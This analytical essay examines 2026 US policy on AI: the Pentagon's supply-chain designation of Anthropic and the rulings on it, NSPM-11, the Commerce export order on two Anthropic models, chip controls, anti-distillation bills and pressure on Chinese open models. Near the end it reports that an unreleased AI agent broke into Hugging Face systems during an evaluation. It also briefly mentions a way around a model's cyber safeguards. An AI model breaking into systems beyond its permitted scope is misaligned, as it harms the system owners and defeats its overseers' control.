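The formal designations followed on 3 March, in two letters that cited different statutes. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls this the first time the government had applied such a designation to an American company. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either statute, in September 2025.

#### The case for the Pentagon

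An army cannot safely depend on a tool that its supplier might withhold during an operation. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a company that supplies something mission-critical should not keep control over how the military lawfully uses it.

Officials pointed to two incidents. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the military call them in real time to request an exception to one of the prohibitions. In January, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the company has suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. But a commander who knew of both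 incidents could reasonably have wanted a firmer guarantee. Lawfare argues that the designation went beyond the statute but accepts that there were real concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a vendor.

#### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had required challenges under the newer law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

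| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Passed in 2010 over attacks on defence systems | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: designation suspended | 8 April: request to suspend it refused |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

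Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. In California, Judge Rita Lin examined whether the company could do this. She found it undisputed that once Anthropic delivers a finished model, it cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test it first.

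By then the government had largely abandoned the claim about back doors and relied on a lack of trust. Lin traced that distrust to Anthropic's public criticism and ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for speech. She also found that officials had skipped steps the law required. Hegseth had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed what he had considered. A four-page memorandum by Michael contained the whole rationale.

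Lin doubted that officials believed the threat they described. The Defense Production Act is for companies the country needs, which is hard to reconcile with calling Anthropic a saboteur. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close here". According to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos in April.

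The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A supplier with good intentions can still be a risk if it might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Katsas accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude through training rather than remote control, but said the military would need new versions, each of which Anthropic trains. He held that the department had punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. He considered the department's failure to give advance notice harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and did not change Hegseth's mind.

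Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage", she read it as requiring deliberate subversion, which does not include openly enforcing a contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept whatever the defence secretary demanded or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

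The two rulings are compatible, since Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them. But Lin held that Hegseth had no authority to impose his wider ban, which would have stopped a defence contractor from using Claude even in its civilian business.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would grant the request.

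#### Whom did officials have to convince?

Trump and Hegseth said the lives of American troops and the commander-in-chief's authority were under threat. They acted before anyone else had to agree, so judges became their most important audience. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the danger of judges managing military supply during an active conflict. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists retired senior officers and 149 former judges among those who filed briefs on Anthropic's side. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials urged the full court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, those who wrote in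 support made a security claim of their own, arguing that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

Salter's test requires that the executive gain new powers, and the supply-chain case comes closer to passing it than the distillation accusations did. If Katsas's reading stands, a defence secretary can treat a supplier's terms of use as a security risk without showing that the supplier is hostile. Few people would have assumed before 2026 that the secretary had this power.

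The designation is hard to justify on Floyd's criteria if something milder would have worked, and an obvious alternative was to buy from another company. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* likewise contrasts the government's "public rupture" with simply winding down the relationship. The majority answered that contractors had built Claude into their own products, and that reviewing every use would have been slow and uncertain. That is a fair reason for a rule covering contractors' military work, but it does not explain the attempt to cut Anthropic off from those companies altogether.

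### NSPM-11 and the power to switch a model off

On 5 June 2026, two days after Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which turned the Pentagon's complaint into a rule for every supplier. It replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), agencies must now prevent anyone, including companies, from switching off, weakening or altering the AI that American forces rely on without officials' prior approval. Carahsoft, which distributes technology to government agencies, summarises this as a guarantee against any "vendor or adversary", so the same provision covers suppliers and enemies.

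The worry about suppliers is reasonable, because few governments would want a supplier to make military decisions for them. In 2022, for example, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships.

Lin found that the way the military runs Claude already prevents Anthropic from doing what NSPM-11 forbids. The rule matters more for a model that a company runs on its own servers and can change at any time. It could also slow down repairs, because a supplier that discovers a way for outsiders to hijack its model might need official approval before fixing it. The length of the delay would depend on how fast officials respond.

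NSPM-11 does not settle the argument that began the dispute. Carahsoft's summary lists a ban on using AI for unlawful surveillance, but Anthropic was worried about lawful surveillance that AI would make far more intrusive. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the Pentagon to update its main policy on autonomous weapons soon, with potentially radical changes. EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

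The referent object is again the soldier who depends on the system. The audience is mainly agency heads, who have to carry out the president's instructions, and companies that want the agencies' business. Trump set aside very little normal procedure, since presidents regularly tell agencies what to require from suppliers. A contract term that every bidder can read beforehand is closer to ordinary procurement than the supply-chain label was. The officials who write and check those contracts will be doing the routine security work that the Paris School describes.

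Crowell & Moring report that agency heads must also end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. Suppliers will find it harder to know what an official might consider a pattern than to know whether they comply with a clause about switching off a model.

### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

A week after NSPM-11, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic because it worried that the restrictions on one of the company's models might fail. The Pentagon had made nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic restricted its models too much.

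*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic released two models built on similar foundations on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards limiting what it would do in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners. At 5.21 pm that Friday, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model.

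Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the order came as a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Amodei. The letter put the models under export controls everywhere outside the United States and for foreign persons inside it. Fortune (2026) noted that this included Anthropic employees who were not citizens. American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but nobody had applied it to particular AI models before. Anthropic cut off both models for every customer that evening, presumably because it could not quickly check everyone's nationality. Its older models stayed available.

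According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, including finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

The restrictions ended in two stages. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the remaining limits on 30 June after a review. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

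Anthropic published more information about Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it also proposed an industry-wide way of scoring how serious a jailbreak is. The company and the government had no such common scale when they judged the same weakness very differently.

#### Was the order about hacking, licensing or revenge?

The best evidence for a real cyber risk comes from Anthropic, which had warned that without safeguards Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage". If officials had good reason to think someone could get around the safeguards, the public was exposed to that risk by Anthropic's own account. Acting quickly also made sense, because an attacker needs only a few days with such a model to find flaws in widely used software.

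The terms of the order do not fit this explanation very well. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, yet Americans could formally keep using Fable 5. The order also covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners had. The government may have used nationality as its test because export law was the quickest tool, or it may have cared more about which countries had the models than about the jailbreak. The partial release fits the second possibility a little better, because Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, and only to American institutions.

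The order can also be seen as improvised licensing. No federal law required a company to get approval before releasing a powerful model, but for 18 days Commerce decided who could use two such models, through letters and a list of approved institutions. Albergotti and Smith noted that a new OpenAI model also had a limited release on 26 June. This reading is compatible with a real danger, since an alarmed government without a licensing system may improvise one. It explains most of what happened, including the gradual return of access.

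The evidence of retaliation is much weaker here than it was for the February measures. The suspicion is natural, because Anthropic was still suing the Pentagon and Judge Lin had already suspended those measures as probable punishment for its speech. But Hegseth and Trump had publicly attacked Anthropic's ideology when they cut it off, whereas Lutnick's department gave a technical reason, worked with the company and lifted the restrictions within three weeks. A government set on punishing Anthropic would probably have kept them for longer, although the shutdown was expensive for the company whatever the motive.

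The audience for Lutnick's claim was very small. He needed only Anthropic's compliance, not a vote or a court order, and he had it within hours. He gave no public notice, held no comment period and published no explanation. Commerce had imposed licence requirements by letter before, on Nvidia's chips in 2022, but never on this kind of target. The department then ended the measure publicly after its review, as Floyd's criteria require. Because it did not publish its evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the threat had passed or had been smaller than officials first thought.

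### The same reasoning in other hands

On 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had written to senators that Alibaba's copying would help Chinese companies reach the hacking ability of its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic had asked for controls on Chinese companies, not on its own customers in Canada or its own engineers, so Lutnick's letter does not show that it got what it asked for. Nor does the letter show that Anthropic's warnings were only a way to hurt competitors, since people can sincerely believe that a technology is dangerous and still disagree with a government about what to do.

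The two exclusions rest on similar arguments. In 2025 Anthropic refused Chinese-owned customers because of what their government could make them do, regardless of their employees' good intentions. A year later Katsas upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic because of what the company could do to Claude, regardless of its "noble intentions". Neither decision required proof of wrongdoing, such as a particular customer having helped the Chinese army or Anthropic having planned sabotage. This kind of reasoning can be sensible, as in the case for keeping Huawei out of 5G networks. But it can be used against almost anyone who supplies or uses an important technology, because nearly all of them could do damage if they chose to or were forced to.

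Procedure is therefore the main limit on such a claim, and it differed between the cases. Anthropic itself refused to deal with certain customers, while Hegseth used the power of the state to try to stop thousands of other companies from dealing with Anthropic. Anthropic could take him to court, where one judge made the government produce its evidence and found it weak. A Singapore company with Chinese owners had no comparable way to challenge Anthropic, though it lost much less, since Anthropic could not stop it from using another company's model.

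The government's positions can also be reconciled. Axios observed that Anthropic was on a Pentagon blacklist as too dangerous for the government's own use, while Commerce considered its models too dangerous for foreigners. A model can be good enough at hacking to worry officials when foreigners have it, and still come from a supplier whose terms the military does not want to depend on. Hegseth did make conflicting claims in a single meeting, when he threatened either to exclude Anthropic as a risk or to compel it to keep supplying the military.

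Wæver thought that calling something a security matter gives state officials a special right to deal with it. A company that makes the same claim does not get that right. It can refuse customers, but for anything more it has to ask the government to act. Officials who accept that access to a model is a security matter may decide for themselves which access is dangerous, and may count the company's own terms of use among the dangers.

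Anthropic's warnings are more closely connected to the Commerce order than to the Pentagon dispute. The Pentagon dispute grew out of a contract negotiation and would probably have arisen even if Anthropic had never mentioned China. Before the Commerce order, Anthropic had told the public that Fable 5 was safe to release only with its safeguards, and Lutnick acted when officials came to doubt those safeguards.

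## What has the security framing changed in export controls?

The June order on Anthropic's models was an unusual use of export law. The United States has mainly used AI export controls to keep powerful chips out of China, starting in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, requires a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, whether for military or civilian use. Officials and Congress had accepted that chips were a security matter long before anyone accused DeepSeek of copying.

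### How the chip controls changed

Nvidia responded to the first rules by designing weaker chips that it could still sell in China, and BIS later restricted those too. From 2025, the US both tightened and loosened its controls.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the rules to chips that Nvidia had adapted for China | Tighter |
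| January 2025 | Biden's officials issue the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Trump's officials require a licence for the H20, Nvidia's newer chip for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | Trump allows H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 for a 25 percent share, and BIS begins to consider licences case by case | Looser |
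| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote use of chips abroad and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule | Mostly tighter |

BIS rates chips by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times the H20's score of about 2,400 and the same as the H100, which Washington has kept out of China since 2022.

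There is a serious security argument for selling the H200 anyway. David Sacks and others argued that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them, while a complete ban would give Huawei a captive market and the money to catch up. The H200 is also a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so if the purpose is to stay ahead, the United States can sell the H200 and withhold Blackwell.

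The government's share of the revenue is harder to reconcile with a threat to survival, because taking a quarter of the price doesn't make a dangerous chip safer. The arrangement suggests that the White House treats China's chip shortage partly as something to bargain with, which counts against the White House on Floyd's test of sincerity.

The licences also weaken the case for emergency sanctions on distillers. A Chinese company needs chips to make good use of Claude's answers, and Kratsios issued his memorandum against distillation three months after BIS had agreed to consider licences for suitable chips. Other parts of the government hold more firmly to the claim of a threat. Many members of Congress have tried to stop the sales, and the agencies behind the September advisory do not run chip licensing. The sales may also be small. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*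 (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, although it earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

### Does distillation strengthen the case for chip controls?

DeepSeek's R1 gave opponents of the controls their best argument, because a Chinese company had built an impressive model despite the controls. Anthropic responded in its February post that distillation undermines the controls by letting Chinese companies close a gap the controls are meant to preserve. It argued that people then see rapid Chinese progress and wrongly conclude that the controls have failed, when much of the progress came from American models. Anthropic added that extracting answers at scale takes advanced chips, so a chip shortage limits distillation as well as ordinary training.

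The last claim needs qualifying, because training on copied text takes little computing. The computing needed to train a given model rises roughly in line with the number of tokens. On Lambert's assumptions, Moonshot collected 34 to 85 billion tokens from Claude. Training on them once would take about 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the computing needed to pretrain the same model on 15 trillion tokens. For MiniMax's larger collection, it would take about 1 to 2 percent. Chips in American data centres generate the copied answers.

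Chips matter less for copying Claude's answers than for the training before and after. A company needs them to pretrain a model good enough to learn from Claude, and again for reinforcement learning, including when Claude grades the attempts. Chip controls therefore limit what a company can do with copied answers much more than how many it can collect. The controls may also make copying more attractive. CNAS lists distillation alongside smuggling, renting foreign hardware and espionage as ways Chinese developers try to overcome them.

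#### Could any Chinese advance count against the controls?

If a Chinese model falls behind, supporters of export controls can say the controls are working. If it catches up, they can blame distillation or smuggled chips and ask for tighter controls. Because they can count either outcome as support, watching who is ahead cannot test their argument.

Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI. Chinese companies would produce this pattern if they had copied the skills that are easiest to extract from American models, or if they had put their limited resources into the most useful skills. CNAS concedes that outsiders cannot distinguish the two explanations.

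Anthropic's argument can still be tested in other ways because it makes claims about causes. A leading Chinese model that demonstrably used few American chips and little copied data would count against the controls. If American companies' new safeguards stopped most copying and Chinese progress continued at the same speed, that would count against distillation as the hidden cause. Kimi K3.1 Pro's large gains in hacking from Moonshot's own training are already some evidence against that explanation. They are weaker evidence about chips, since Kratsios has accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted ones abroad.

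Opponents of the controls can make the same mistake in reverse, by crediting each Chinese advance to ingenuity that shortages forced and blaming each delay on causes other than the controls. Both sides would do better to predict how a particular rule will affect release dates and training budgets, and then check whether they were right.

### What would H.R. 8283 do?

H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, is the main legislative proposal against distillers. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it unanimously a week later. Huizenga called model extraction "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion", according to PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*. The bill describes both national security and the companies' intellectual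 property as under threat.

As introduced, the bill would work in stages:

- Within 180 days of enactment, the State Department and other agencies would identify foreign companies that had extracted capabilities from closed American models, and the resellers that had supplied them with false accounts.
- The Commerce Department would report the findings to Congress, mostly in unclassified form, and update them annually for three years.
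- The State Department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those responsible.
- A committee of officials would vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, and the president could impose sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

The broad definition of an attack covers anyone who, without authorisation, uses a closed model to build or improve another model and in doing so evades access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms of service that forbid this use. Because breaking the terms is enough, even without deception, the companies that write them would decide part of what counts as a threat to national security.

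The bill applies to companies based in China or Russia and to any other foreign person who commits such an attack. A Canadian start-up that openly trained a model on GPT's answers in violation of OpenAI's terms could be put on the public list, while xAI could not, because it is American. Huizenga kept the clause on other foreign persons in a version of the bill filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June.

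The timing of the Entity List vote is odd. As introduced, the bill requires a vote only on companies caught attacking after the first assessment, yet the vote is due just 30 days after that assessment's deadline. The campaigns Anthropic described in February would not trigger it. This may be careless drafting, or it may give companies a chance to stop. The president could still impose sanctions for earlier attacks, but would not have to. Just Security defends this discretion because it lets the president offer to withhold sanctions if the companies close their false accounts and make commitments the United States can verify.

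Just Security also sees value in the assessment because it would examine how each company used distillation and make some of the government's evidence public. But the bill's order is strange, since Section 2 declares that model extraction threatens national security before Section 4 directs officials to find out how serious the consequences have been.

### Could the government act without a new law?

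Commerce can already put companies on the Entity List. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends considering this for companies that carry out such attacks, and notes that BIS would then normally refuse licences to supply them. The memo also predicts that a listing would signal to cloud companies and chip distributors that dealing with these firms is risky.

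Z.AI's experience suggests that a listing might not stop the copying. The company has been on the list since January 2025 but has kept releasing strong models, and the security agencies named it as a distiller in September. American companies already need licences to sell advanced chips to any Chinese laboratory, so a listing adds mainly restrictions on lesser goods and software. The listing may still have slowed Z.AI's work or made it more expensive.

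Another possible tool is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. It requires the president to identify foreigners who have knowingly stolen, or benefited from the theft of, important American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. The president must impose at least five of twelve sanctions on each. The government first used the law on 24 February 2026, a day after Anthropic's post, but in a case about stolen hacking tools. IAPS acknowledges that treating a model's extracted capabilities as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation. The law could apply to resellers, because it also covers people who give significant support to a theft.

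IAPS also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write defensive standards for companies that serve models. Smaller providers could use these to spot suspicious accounts without an emergency declaration.

### Why is a service harder to control than a chip?

American export rules apply to goods, software and technology. A company that ships an Nvidia chip to Malaysia exports a good. If a data centre there rents time on the chip to a company in Beijing, the chip stays in Malaysia, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that selling computing as a service is not in itself an export of the computer. Selling a model's answers through an API works the same way. Some answers, such as instructions for making a restricted weapon, might count as controlled technology, but most help with ordinary programming would not.

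Export law also mainly regulates the supplier. Anthropic already refuses Chinese customers, so the distillers use false accounts to get access without its knowledge. A new export ban would require Anthropic and its cloud partners to do more checks, but a Chinese company willing to lie about its identity might continue anyway. Just Security accepts that listings and sanctions would place real burdens on American cloud providers and would need grace periods and exemptions.

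Emergency-powers sanctions avoid part of this problem because they can block payments and services as well as shipments. But Congress has barred presidents from using the emergency law to restrict "informational materials", and judges relied on that limit in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Companies could argue that the exception also protects a model's written answers or published weights.

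The June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 treated access to a model as an export, but it was too short-lived to settle how far the power to control such access extends.

### The November rule on remote use

The rule that took effect on 19 November addresses the service problem by controlling chips based on who will use them. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China and certain other countries.

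"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 H100s, or just over a third of the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported using to train V3. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between linked data centres. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS fears diversion. Qualifying companies headquartered in the US are exempt from these requirements.

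Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is using the data centres' need for more chips as leverage over a service they already sell. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable.

The effect on Chinese companies could be large. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. The estimate is second-hand and assumes a complete loss, whereas the rule allows licences and does not restrict smaller amounts of computing. If the estimate is roughly right, it supports the view that chips are a serious constraint on Moonshot. Supporters and opponents of the controls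 can check the prediction in 2027.

The same rule removed the export control that the Diffusion Rule had placed on the weights of certain advanced AI models. BIS had not enforced the Diffusion Rule since May 2025, and a control on weights would not have stopped anyone from copying a model's answers. Still, officials who had spent the year warning about the loss of American AI capabilities removed one of the few export controls written for models themselves.

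### What is in the defence bill?

Congress is also close to passing stricter chip controls as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, as Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, note. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report of 3 December that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip measures for the first time. According to Faisal, his was the last approval that negotiators needed to add three bills:

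- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote use of advanced chips. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, and would give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules.

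None of the three was law by 5 December. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, it will limit Trump's freedom to sell chips to China, so a security claim will have reduced the executive's discretion. Salter's test is whether such a claim increases that discretion, but Congress would still be restricting trade in the name of national security. Beijing had already condemned the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

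H.R. 8283 is not one of the three, and it does not appear to have reached the House floor as an amendment to the defence bill either. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists the amendments, and Huizenga's entry concerns missile technology for AUKUS, America's defence pact with Australia and Britain.

### Which changes came from the distillation claims?

The distillation accusations first became detailed in February 2026, so the start of any policy already under way by then needs another explanation. The official reasons for a policy and its legal text provide a further check on whether the accusations motivated it.

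| Measure | Earlier steps | What it addresses | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April memorandum and September advisory | OpenAI's 2025 complaints | Distillation | Issued, without penalties |
| H.R. 8283 | None directly comparable | Distillation | Passed by a House committee |
| Remote-access rule | House bill on remote access passed in 2024 | Chips in foreign data centres | In force |
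| AI Overwatch Act | GAIN AI Act, proposed in 2025 | Chip sales and remote use | Planned for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Introduced in May 2025 | Smuggled chips | Planned for the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Controls on chipmaking machines since 2022 | Chipmaking machines | Planned for the defence bill |

The distillation claims clearly led to the memorandum, the advisory and H.R. 8283, but the evidence that they led to the remote-access rule is weak. BIS (2026) justified the rule as stopping companies from getting round chip controls through data centres in third countries, and its announcement does not mention distillation. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, called the rule "long-awaited". BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. This shows that security officials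 were closely involved, but not that distillation was their reason.

MeriTalk reported that Congress considered adding the GAIN AI Act, a chip bill, to the previous year's defence bill but left it out. Faisal writes that Nvidia had lobbied against the act with the White House's support. A year later, the chip measures had enough support to go forward, but their main provisions deal with hardware, and the case for them does not depend on Chinese companies having trained on Claude.

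When Zhou reviewed the record in mid-October, no accused company had been added to the Entity List over distillation. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November rule includes no new listings. The binding controls of 2026 therefore come mostly from the older dispute over chips.

Distillation may have helped these measures indirectly by giving supporters an answer to the argument that DeepSeek had proved the controls useless. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, presents H.R. 8283 as closing a "loophole" in the chip controls, and Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5 and obtaining restricted chips at the same time. A legislator who hears both charges together may well support tougher chip rules because of both. However, the official reasons published so far contain no evidence that anyone changed a vote or a draft because of distillation.

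## What has the security framing done to open models and open research?

The binding controls of 2026 restrict chips, and an American company can generally still download a Chinese model and build a product on it. But security claims also affect three kinds of openness in AI: the publication of model weights, outsiders' ability to use and study closed models, and collaboration and sharing of results between scientists in rival countries. Chinese open-weight models have so far faced more threats of restriction than actual rules. Closed American models have become harder to study. Scientific exchange between the United States and China began to shrink years before anyone complained about distillation.

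### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model so far and reports that systems built on Alibaba's and Huawei's chips could already run it.

Axios reported on 20 July that parts of the Trump administration were again trying to restrict Chinese models. 华侨网's *下黑手！Kimi K3发布后，美国政府被曝考虑对中国AI模型实施限制措施* (2026) ("Foul play! After Kimi K3's release, US government reportedly considers restricting Chinese AI models") summarises the report, which relied on anonymous sources. They said that in 2025 officials had considered:

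- putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List
- issuing a public warning about the laboratories, to discourage American companies from using their models
- letting companies use Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for data leaks
- writing a rule against Chinese open models under the Commerce Department's powers over technology supply chains.

Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped the supply-chain rule. By July 2026 some of the leading sceptics had left the government, including Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser. One source said the current plan was to stress the dangers of Chinese models rather than ban them. Another said that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies propose that the government ban open models. If that is right, some of the pressure for a ban comes from companies that would gain from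 it.

On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against laboratories that had built their models on "theft", and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. A watermark could show that text came from an American model, but not whether the laboratory obtained it through false accounts or found it on the web. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Kratsios said the next day that legitimate distillation was fair but covert theft was not.

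Officials could order cloud companies to stop hosting K3, but a ban would be hard to enforce on private copies (Uko, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer has published a model, controls work only at certain chokepoints. Chinese experts cited in Zhang (2026), *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, said a ban would expose weaknesses in American AI without stopping Chinese progress.

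Governments have found it easier to restrict what they use themselves. Zhou lists procurement bans among the American responses. Texas, for example, barred the DeepSeek app from state employees' official devices in January 2025. The app sends users' questions to servers in China. A university can run DeepSeek's weights on its own machines without sending anything there, although the model may still have flaws or hidden behaviour. A rule that treats the app and the weights alike therefore blocks some uses that do not carry the app's main risk.

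Congress has also put pressure on American companies that build on Chinese models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report comparing these models to Huawei's equipment. Small rural carriers kept buying from Huawei after Congress's 2012 warning because the equipment was cheap and worked, and taxpayers later paid billions to remove it. The committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track.

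Huawei is a good comparison for how dependence grows, but a weaker one for how hard it is to end. A carrier has to send people up towers to replace radios, while a software company can often change models by editing some code and retesting its product. The company has more to redo if it has trained the Chinese model on its own data. The committee's recommendations start with building an American alternative and finding out which models companies are running, and none of their five headings is a general ban.

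### Who would pay for restrictions?

In Interconnects, Lambert doubts that Congress would ban open models outright, but he worries about vague rules that create legal risk for anyone using a model whose maker may have copied Claude, or that demand paperwork a small contributor cannot manage. Western academics and small companies would lose most because they depend on models they can modify and run cheaply. Lambert expects American replacements would take at least six months to build and win users. By then, many researchers would have moved to closed platforms or other subjects, while Chinese companies would probably keep copying.

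Lambert has an interest in the outcome, but the House committee, which is much more hostile to Chinese AI, agrees that the United States has no open-weight alternative to Chinese models at the price and performance customers want. The two disagree about whether this makes Chinese models too useful to restrict or too dangerous to depend on.

A ban could also hurt American defenders. During an evaluation in July, an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts open models. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM 5.2 in its response. An American model might have worked just as well, but an American ban would have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM 5.2 while leaving it available to attackers abroad.

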